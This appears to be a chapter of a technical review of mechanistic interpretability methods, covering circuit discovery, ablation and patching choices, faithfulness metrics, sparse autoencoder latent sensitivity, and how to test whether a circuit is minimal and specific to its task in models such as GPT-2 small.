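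IOI prompts can vary in structure as well as in word frequency, because the right answer can be either the first or the second name in the sentence. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that GPT-2 small handles these two orders differently.

Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for a single prompt and needs neither patching nor a second prompt. It starts from a head that attends from one token to another and asks what caused that attention:

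1. Split the residual stream at each token into the contributions of earlier components.
2. Split each contribution into the directions that can affect this head's attention.
3. Calculate how the attention would change without the most influential pieces, removing them one at a time until it falls below a threshold.
4. Treat the removed pieces as signals that caused the attention, and repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote them.

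The researchers traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly, across both name orders and 15 wordings. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, counting two connections as the same only if they carried the same signal. They then grouped similar circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups that matched the two name orders, with no clear division by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that matched the wordings.

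In GPT-2 small, the main difference was in the signals that reached head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover attends to it. When the answer is the first name, this signal would point to the wrong person, and the name mover relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure.

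Random variation would not sort circuits by name order, so the groups are better evidence of a real difference than low overlap alone. The descriptions of the signals are less certain because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals from GPT-2 small met the researchers' standard for being interpretable. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this study did not test circuits from one group on prompts from another, so it doesn't show how much the difference matters for the model's answers.

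When a circuit changes with the prompts, one reading is that it was an artefact of the original dataset. Another is that the network has several mechanisms and the researchers claimed too much for the one they found. The copying experiment adds the possibility that the search chose between interchangeable connections. Comparing circuits within and between formats, and testing each on the other's prompts, can help to distinguish these cases:

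| What the researchers observe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Circuits differ about as much within a format as between formats, and each works on both | The connections are interchangeable |
| Circuits are similar within a format but differ between formats, and each works well only on its own | The network uses different mechanisms, and the original claim was too broad |
| The circuit fails on new prompts of the kind it was supposed to cover, although the full model succeeds | The circuit is an artefact of the original prompts |

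For IOI in GPT-2 small, the evidence suggests that the claim was too broad. The name mover copies the right name in both orders, so Wang and colleagues' description of its role still holds, but the idea that the same signals always direct it to that name needs revising. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with both orders, which would have hidden the difference.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran it on mGPT, a multilingual model. The model reused many of the same components in each language, but some of the signals between them were language-specific. A claim about which heads matter can therefore apply more widely than a claim about the signals between them.

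### Testing latents on new texts

Naming a latent, or any other direction in a network, after the texts that activate it most strongly can be misleading. In a study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), the apparent meaning of a direction changed with the dataset. Each dataset covers only some of the inputs a network can receive, and its top examples may share a topic or style that has little to do with what the direction represents on other inputs. A simple precaution is to collect the top examples from several datasets and check whether the same name fits all of them.

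Even a good set of examples shows only texts that activate a latent, and leaves out similar texts that don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such texts by giving a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and asking it to write ten more like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate the latent. The language model never saw a description of the latent, so a badly worded explanation could not lower the score.

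The researchers tested 2,061 latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, and most did well. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for auto-interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the latents with apparently good explanations did not activate on at least half of the new texts.

Each latent's score is rough because it is based on only ten texts. If the texts were independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2, so the 23 lowest-scoring latents are the more convincing cases.

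The generated texts might also have been poor imitations. To check this, the researchers mixed generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with real examples and with texts for unrelated latents, and asked people to judge them without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated.

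Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity: 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. One known cause is that a specific latent can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics latent may not activate on a text about algebra because a separate algebra latent does. The mathematics latent's name is then misleading, because it responds only to mathematics that no other latent covers.

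The study excluded latents that activated too rarely to provide 15 examples and latents that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the text. This removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. The averages therefore describe fairly common latents that activate with little context, and the excluded ones could be better or worse.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, focused on rarer latents in TopK SAEs and measured how often an active latent stayed active after a paraphrase. On layer 8 of GPT-2, latents that were active on at least half of the inputs nearly always stayed active. Those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs did so much less often, and in the largest SAE their rate was 47% on a separate set of 1,712 text pairs.

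The researchers then varied k (the number of latents kept on each input) and the size of the dictionary separately:

| What they varied | Smallest value | Middle value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64 or 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144 or 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

The average sensitivity of the rarer latents fell as k increased and barely changed with dictionary size. With a larger k, the cutoff falls among many latents with nearly equal scores, so a slight change in wording can reorder them. One latent was ranked 128th out of the 128 allowed. After a paraphrase that kept the meaning of the sentence, it dropped to 155th and became inactive. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

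The two studies appear to disagree. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose slightly when more latents were active at once. However, they used different kinds of SAE and averaged over all the latents they could test. In the TopK study, raising k also makes many latents active more often, so the "rare" group probably contains different latents at each setting. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations over a whole text before measuring sensitivity, although the SAE had learned to reconstruct single-token activations. Their percentages may not apply when latents are examined one token at a time, as is usual.

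A latent with low sensitivity to paraphrases is not necessarily an artefact. If it tracks the word "car", it should not activate when a paraphrase uses "automobile" instead. That failure to activate counts against calling it a latent for vehicles. Researchers can check which description is right by writing some paraphrases that keep the key word and others that replace it.

A latent can also be active on texts where its name doesn't apply. Suppose a latent is much more active on worked solutions to mathematics problems than on ordinary prose, and researchers call it a "reasoning feature". Worked solutions also contain many words such as "therefore" and "wait", and the latent may respond only to those. To test this, researchers can find the tokens most closely associated with the latent and insert a few of them into ordinary prose without reasoning. If the latent becomes about as active as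 it was on the worked solutions, the words alone can explain its activity.

Inserting words can make a text strange, so researchers should also insert the same number of unrelated words as a control. They can also rewrite a worked solution without the words associated with the latent. If the latent activates on the rewritten solution but not on the altered prose, it is more likely to represent reasoning, although it might still track some other aspect of how people write solutions. A latent that fails both tests should not be labelled "reasoning", but it may still correspond to something the network represents.

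## Changing the intervention and the metric

The 87% figure that Wang and colleagues reported for their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit depends on how they ablated the other heads and averaged the results. A finding that holds under only one of several reasonable tests may be an artefact of that test.

### What replaces the activation

An ablation has to put something in place of the activation it removes. Suppose a model's logit difference on some prompt is 4.0, and a component outside the claimed circuit contributes 1.2 of it. Over a set of comparison prompts the component contributes 1.0 on average, and on one particular prompt from that set it contributes 0.6. Ablating it then gives three different scores:

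| Replacement | Component's contribution | Logit difference | Share of the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.8 | 70% |
| The average | 1.0 | 3.8 | 95% |
| Its value on the other prompt | 0.6 | 3.4 | 85% |

Setting a component's activation to zero removes everything it contributes, including what it contributes on every prompt. Replacing the activation with its average over similar prompts, or with its value on one of them, keeps whatever those prompts share. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, for example, so these replacements preserve the information that the next word should be a name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) therefore recommends zero for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and the average for those who only want to know how the model picks the right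 one. An average over general web text would not suit the second purpose, because it would remove most of the shared information too.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the program. An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the true circuit and penalised three search algorithms for missing it. But the algorithms used values from other inputs, so the connection had no effect in their tests. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit using the same intervention as the algorithms, and made all three algorithms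 work on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

Replacing activations with values from another input can also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating the entire model with average activations gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as random guessing. Using activations from prompts about athletes who played a different sport gave 0%. A circuit that scored 30% would be no better than guessing against the first baseline but well above the second, so researchers should report the fully ablated model's score.

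Corrupting a prompt with random noise is riskier than swapping in similar words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the two methods, restoring one component at a time after either adding noise to the embeddings of the important words or replacing those words, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". An influential earlier study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP blocks. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, at two to five times the height of the barely visible peak with swapped words.

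The two methods also picked out different heads on the IOI task, although all of them belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit. One duplicate token head normally helps the model's performance, but adding noise to the embeddings made it appear to do harm. The head also largely stopped attending to the first "John". Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise puts the model into a state that real text never produces, and they recommend swapping words instead. They don't claim that the noise results are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave the sharper peak.

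### How the IOI score changes

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven circuit studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices. They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit. Their score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, so it can exceed 100%. (A score of 120% would count as 80% under Wang and colleagues' formula, which penalises a gap in either direction.)

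| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

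Ablating connections is the most important change for testing the original claim. Wang and colleagues described particular connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating heads, which leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, including those missing from their diagram. Keeping only the specified connections, at the specified token positions, matches their claim most closely, and it produced a larger logit difference than the full model did. The connections they left out must therefore reduce the logit difference on balance. This counts against the diagram as a complete account, though not against the name movers.

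The score was also consistently higher when the right answer was the second name in the sentence (the BABA order, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than when it was the first (the ABBA order). That fits Franco and colleagues' finding that different signals direct a name mover in the two orders.

These effects can vary in direction between circuits. Taking token positions into account raised the IOI score but sharply lowered the score of a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that much of the Python circuit's computation happens at positions its discoverers had left out.

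### The order of averaging

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging can give a very different result. Take three invented prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 80% |
| Prompt 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
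| Average | 3.33 | 2.93 | 152% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.93/3.33, or 88%, while the average of the ratios is 152%. Prompt 3 causes nearly all of the disagreement. The circuit is off by 1.0 on that prompt, less than its error of 1.5 on prompt 1, but dividing by 0.5 turns that into an error of 200%. If the circuit had scored −0.5 there instead of 1.5, the ratio of averages would have fallen by 20 percentage points and the average of ratios by 133.

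The ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts where the model is confident, whereas the average of ratios counts every prompt equally but can depend on a few near-ties. For the real IOI circuit, some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Neither average describes such a distribution well, so it is better to report the median and the spread, along with the average error in logits, which requires no division.

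Measuring probabilities instead of logits can also hide a component's effect. A probability cannot fall below zero, so if corrupting the prompt has already made the right answer very unlikely, a component that makes it even less likely will seem to do nothing. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which can keep falling, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

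### The settings of an automated search

All of these choices also enter the search for a circuit. In a further experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the settings of EAP and its variants. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared the circuits from seven combinations of settings with a median circuit, which was identical to one of the seven. Three of the seven show how far the circuits could diverge:

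| How the method combined scores | Replacement activation | Connections | Disagreement with the model | Jaccard index with the median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Average | 28 | 19% | 1.000 |
| Sum | Another input | 16 | 20% | 0.571 |
| Median | Another input | 10 | 20% | 0.086 |

The index of 0.086 comes from changing two settings at once, but the sizes of the circuits make it possible to separate the effects. An index of 0.571 between circuits of 16 and 28 connections means that all 16 were among the 28, so changing the replacement only made the circuit smaller. Switching from the sum to the median then replaced most of those 16, since the resulting circuit of 10 shared just three connections with the circuit of 28. The difference in size accounts for some of the low overlap, because the index would have been only 0.36 even if all 10 connections had been among the 28.

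The three circuits look equally good by error rate. However, all five circuits the researchers found with activations from another input disagreed with the model on 20% of prompts, even though they ranged from 10 to 23 connections. The error rate may therefore depend more on how the rest of the network was ablated than on which connections remained. Testing a circuit with no connections would show whether it does.

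The IOI results for the same model are weaker evidence of instability. The seven circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. One had an index of 0.071 with the median circuit, but a few connections can change the index a lot in circuits this small. As in the bootstrap test, the instability may be specific to inadequate circuits.

GPT-2 small provides a better test, because its IOI circuits gave a different answer from the model on only 10% to 14% of prompts. Their overlap with the median circuit still ranged from 0.042 to 1.000. Most of that range came from switching between versions of the search method. One version returned five connections, only one of which was among the median circuit's 20. When the researchers used one version of EAP-IG and changed only the replacement or the way it combined scores, the overlap never fell below 0.78.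 So even accurate circuits can depend on the method, though some settings have little effect.

Across 330 circuits for greater-than in GPT-2 small, with many settings varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections ever appeared, so the search wasn't choosing connections arbitrarily. The most common connection, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, was in 92% of the circuits. That agrees with Hanna and colleagues' finding that late MLP blocks do most of the computation for this task. A connection that appears under nearly every setting is much better supported than one that appears only under a particular setting.

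Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts with noise of different strengths, from 0.01 to 5. The circuits found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength, and their overlap was most erratic at around 0.2. Small and large disturbances may act through different components, so changing the strength partly changes the question. The researchers recommend testing a range of strengths and reporting which parts of the circuit persist.

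### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Researchers who think a concept corresponds to a direction, and not to a whole component, can patch the activation along that direction alone. If h is the current activation, h′ is the activation from another input, and v is a direction of length one, then:

patched activation = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

The dot product measures how far the two activations differ along v, and the patch leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as though the concept had changed, even when the model does not use direction v. The change in output is therefore not enough to show that the model stores the concept in that direction.

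Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and calculates:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The value h₁ varies with the input, but it has no effect on the output. The value h₂ would affect the output, but it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the number through. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5:

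| Patched direction | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but patching along the diagonal between them works as well as patching h₃. h₁ differs by 4 between the inputs, and patching along the diagonal turns that difference into a change of 2 in h₁ and 2 in h₂. Only the change in h₂ affects the output, and h₂ would have stayed at 0 without the patch.

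This can happen in many ways in an MLP block. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the hidden space, have no effect on anything later. Some of them will still vary with the input. A search for any direction with the right effect can combine one of these with a direction that is normally inactive.

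Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that carries the position of the right name, first or second, to the name movers. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a linear alignment map so that patching has the intended effect. They searched the MLP block in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task, and separately the residual stream just after it. From each direction they found, they then removed the part that later components could not read, and patched again. For the residual stream, they kept only the part that the name movers could read. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

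| Location | Direction found by DAS | Without the unreadable part | All activations at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction passes, because it hardly needs the unreadable part. The MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP block, which includes that direction, even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. It is a warning sign when a direction has a much larger effect than the whole block containing it, and checking for this takes only one more patch after patching the direction. The researchers tested on new names and sentence templates, so memorised training prompts don't explain these results. They also found a stronger direction in the same block after replacing its weights with random ones.

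They found a similar pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the unreadable part of that direction. This could explain why Hase and colleagues had found that a method for editing facts works even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store them. The edit may open a new route to the output.

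### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They object to the word "illusion" because activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good description of a distributed representation will usually include some of that variation. In their view, a patch that works this way reveals something about the network's geometry.

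Wu and colleagues also use the copying network to argue that the test rejects good directions. The output depends only on how far the hidden values extend along (0, 2, 1). So h₃, the direction that really carries the number, also has a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an unreadable part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching with the readable part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This keeps only 20% of the original effect, so h₃ fails the test.

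This calculation leaves the readable part at less than half of its original length, whereas the patching formula requires a direction of length one. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss even larger. In fact, after rescaling, the patch gives:

(1, 0, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 2, 1) = (1, 1.6, 1.8)

The output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so h₃ passes after all, but so does the diagonal. Because the network has only one output, only one line in the hidden space can affect it, and removing the unreadable part of either direction leaves that same line. We therefore can't use this example to show that the test wrongly rejects h₃ or that the test works. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that the labels in their toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden space makes the diagonal the faithful direction and turns the other two into the irrelevant and inactive ones.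 They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

A better objection is that the effect is too small. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about half but leaves the answer the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a consistent shift of around 50% from one of them is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

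The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. The researchers found each direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only make the model say "Rome", which many directions could do. It would then not be a candidate for where the model stores the locations of landmarks, so showing that it is misleading proves little about DAS when researchers train it on many examples and test it on separate ones.

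The two groups still agree about where the name-position signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching the residual stream after layer 8 gave the predicted answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP block. They concluded that MLP activations contain hardly any of this information. A researcher who had relied on the 46.7% would have located the signal in the wrong place. The claim that the model uses that direction would be an artefact, whether or not "illusion" is the right word.

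The comparison with the whole component can miss a real mechanism, because a block might contain two directions that both carry the concept but cancel each other out when the whole block is patched. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but consider it unlikely as a general explanation. Their results suggest that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components contains a direction that appears to work, so nearly every block would need such a pair.

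### Self-repair and misleading null results

An intervention can also hide a component that the model uses. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious cause of such backups.

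Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference. When a researcher ablates it, later heads detect that the answer is missing and add 1.8 that they would not otherwise have added. The logit difference falls by only 0.2:

total effect = direct contribution − compensation = 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2

If other components compensate when a head is ablated, the ablation may have little effect, and a search that keeps components with large effects would drop the head even though it supplied the answer in the intact model. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit compensate in this way. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks tend to make the model's most likely next word less likely. This could also hide an ablation's effect, because the late blocks may lower the word's score less when an earlier component no longer raises it.

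One remedy is to ablate the head while holding all later components at the values they had in the intact run. Those components then can't compensate, and the logit difference falls by the full 2.0. Path patching directly from the head to the output measures the same effect. But this method misses heads that affect the output through other heads, as the S-inhibition heads do, so a small direct effect doesn't show that a component is uninvolved either.

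Researchers can also ablate the suspected backups together with the head, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore the head's original activation. In the network with two sufficient pathways, restoring A alone recovers the right output, even though ablating A alone changes nothing. But if the output requires two components at once, restoring only one does nothing, while ablating either breaks the output. If a component shows no effect when ablated, researchers should try restoring it before leaving it out of the circuit, and vice versa.

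## Measuring how much of the model a circuit covers and whether it is specific to its task

Backup heads and self-repair give researchers a reason to add components to a circuit, since any they leave out might matter. But each addition makes the circuit a larger part of the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that the entire network has a faithfulness of 1, the best possible score, but that calling it a circuit explains nothing. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) selected circuits of 30 to 1,000 connections for the indirect object identification (IOI) task and notes that larger ones are generally more faithful but less localised. High faithfulness is therefore weak evidence when the circuit contains much of the model.

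### How size grows with faithfulness

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this trade-off on the IOI task. He trained GPT-2 small further on a billion tokens of web text, ranked its connections with EAP-IG, and counted how many of the top ones a circuit needed to recover a given share of the behaviour:

share recovered = (circuit's score − fully ablated model's score) / (full model's score − fully ablated model's score)

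He also trained a second copy on the same text using adversarial training. Half of its training objective came from inputs whose token embeddings had been changed slightly to make prediction as hard as possible. Both models preferred the right name on more than 99% of prompts.

| Share of the behaviour recovered | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections needed, ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
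| Connections needed, adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

For the ordinary model, going from 85% to 95% increased the circuit from 3% of the network's 32,491 connections to about half. Finding that half the connections can do the task shows little more than that the other half are mostly unnecessary. The true minimum may be smaller, because Elimadi tested only certain sizes and ranking the connections better might reduce the number needed.

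The adversarially trained model needed only 2,000 connections for the same 95%, so a circuit's size partly reflects how the network was trained. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training designed to shrink circuits. In a coarser graph of GPT-2 small with 2,041 connections, this training reduced the IOI circuit from 256 connections to 58 at the same 95% accuracy. Both experiments changed the network, so they don't show that the larger circuit was a wrong description of the original network.

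### How size depends on the unit

Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit can look large or tiny depending on what one counts:

| Unit | In the circuit | In GPT-2 small | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 38 | 156 | 24% |
| Connections | 1,041 | 32,491 | About 3% |
| Heads at particular token positions | – | – | 1.1% |

The 24% includes all 12 MLP blocks, because Wang and colleagues left them all running. The last figure is the one they report in their introduction. It is low because most of the circuit's heads have a role at only one or two positions in the sentence.

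The connection count comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC search algorithm, and the total comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They define connections slightly differently, so the 3% is approximate. Of the 32,491 connections in the total, 28,512 are between heads, with three for each pair of heads in different layers. A circuit that keeps a fraction f of the heads and every connection between them keeps only about f² of these connections, which is about 3% when f is 18%. The percentage of connections is therefore lower than the percentage of heads mostly because each connection involves a pair of heads, and it doesn't mean that the behaviour has been located more precisely.

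Counting connections separately at each token position makes the total larger still. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives an average of about 593,000 connections for IOI prompts in one name order. The total grows with prompt length, so a circuit that involves a few fixed positions would seem smaller, as a share of the total, on longer prompts.

A circuit's stated size can also be smaller than the part of the network that researchers leave running when they test it. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their copying circuits first with only the selected connections active, then with every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. Researchers who report a circuit's size as a percentage should state which unit they count and whether their test removed everything outside the circuit.

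### Comparing published circuits with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied the same tests to six circuits. Two come from small transformers built from known programs. One calculates the share of characters that are "x", as in Miller and colleagues' example, and the other reverses a sequence. Another two are the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. The last two, from small attention-only transformers, are the docstring circuit for Python functions and an induction circuit that repeats earlier text (finishing "Durs" with "ley" after "Dursley" has appeared).

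They defined three strict tests:

- **Preserved behaviour.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The circuit passes if its chance of winning is within 10 percentage points of one half.
- **Localisation.** Once researchers ablate the circuit, the rest of the model should have no information about the task. Its scores should therefore be statistically independent of the full model's scores on the same prompts.
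- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter. To set a standard, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this thousands of times. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it does not clearly matter more than removing most of the random additions.

The percentages in the table show how often the circuit outscored the full model:

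| Circuit | Preserved behaviour | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper reports it inconsistently. In the main table, the circuit passes the minimality test, but in an appendix it fails, with fewer than half of the connections mattering significantly more than the random additions.

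Failing the test of preserved behaviour does not necessarily mean that a circuit behaves very differently from the model. The test counts how often the circuit's logit difference is above or below the model's and ignores the size of the gap. A circuit that is always 0.01 below the model would therefore fail, while one that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. A circuit passes the localisation test when the researchers find no significant relationship, which can also happen because they had too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

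The IOI and greater-than circuits failed the minimality tests because they included unnecessary connections. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or about 50% of the greater-than circuit's, left faithfulness roughly unchanged. These failures don't cast doubt on the connections that did matter.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, each built by adding random paths between the input and the output until it reached a chosen size. To pass, a circuit had to be significantly more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, which meant beating about 96 of the 100. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits containing 30% of it.

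It would be a mistake to conclude that the IOI circuit is better than the induction circuit. Suppose a behaviour needs m connections and a random circuit contains a fraction f of the network. If each connection had an independent chance of inclusion, the probability that the random circuit contains everything necessary would be:

probability = fᵐ

With f = 0.9, this probability is 59% for a behaviour that needs 5 connections and 0.5% for one that needs 50. A circuit with many necessary connections can therefore easily outperform very large random circuits, because the random circuits nearly always lack at least one of those connections. For a behaviour that needs 5 connections, the random circuits have to be much smaller before they fail regularly (with f = 0.3, the probability falls to 0.2%). Shi and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how often a random circuit contained the whole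 published circuit. The induction circuit matched the expected pattern better than the docstring circuit.

Beating random circuits shows that the choice of connections matters, but many different choices may be equally good, as the interchangeable copying circuits were.

Ablating the published circuits gave less consistent results. Ablating any of the four from trained models did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from the whole model instead, ablating the docstring circuit was no longer clearly more damaging. For IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit, but only when they replaced the ablated activations with ones from another prompt. This may be because a fully ablated model gives its ordinary answer to the other prompt, while a partly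 ablated one mixes signals from both prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Ablating another task's circuit

*MechRL* (2026) uses "specificity" to mean a comparison with random circuits of the same size. That comparison can't show whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for other tasks. If a model needs certain components for everything it does, those components will outperform random sets on every task, and a researcher who studies only IOI may call them the IOI circuit.

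Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used EAP-IG and relevance patching, a similar method with different rules for passing importance backwards through the network. For each task they did the following:

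1. They scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples and kept the top K%, with K set to 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30. The units were either components (heads and MLP blocks) or single MLP neurons.
2. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least a given share of these 1,000 circuits, usually half.
3. They set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.
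4. They did the same with a matched control, a random set of units from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

Reuse measures how far the examples agree. For one example, it is the fraction of that example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, and the researchers average this over all examples. The control enters into a measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

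Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, 65% with the control set removed and 20% with the circuit removed. The circuit's necessity is (65 − 20)/80, or 0.56. The formula subtracts from the control's 65% rather than the full model's 80% because removing any large set of components will do some harm.

To measure specificity, they compared the damage from different circuits on the same task:

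specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and the other circuits lower it by 68 on average, the gap is 2 points. The main results use the top 10% of units:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
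|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits were consistent from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. The 5.4-point gap for relevance patching comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros changed the component results little, giving gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

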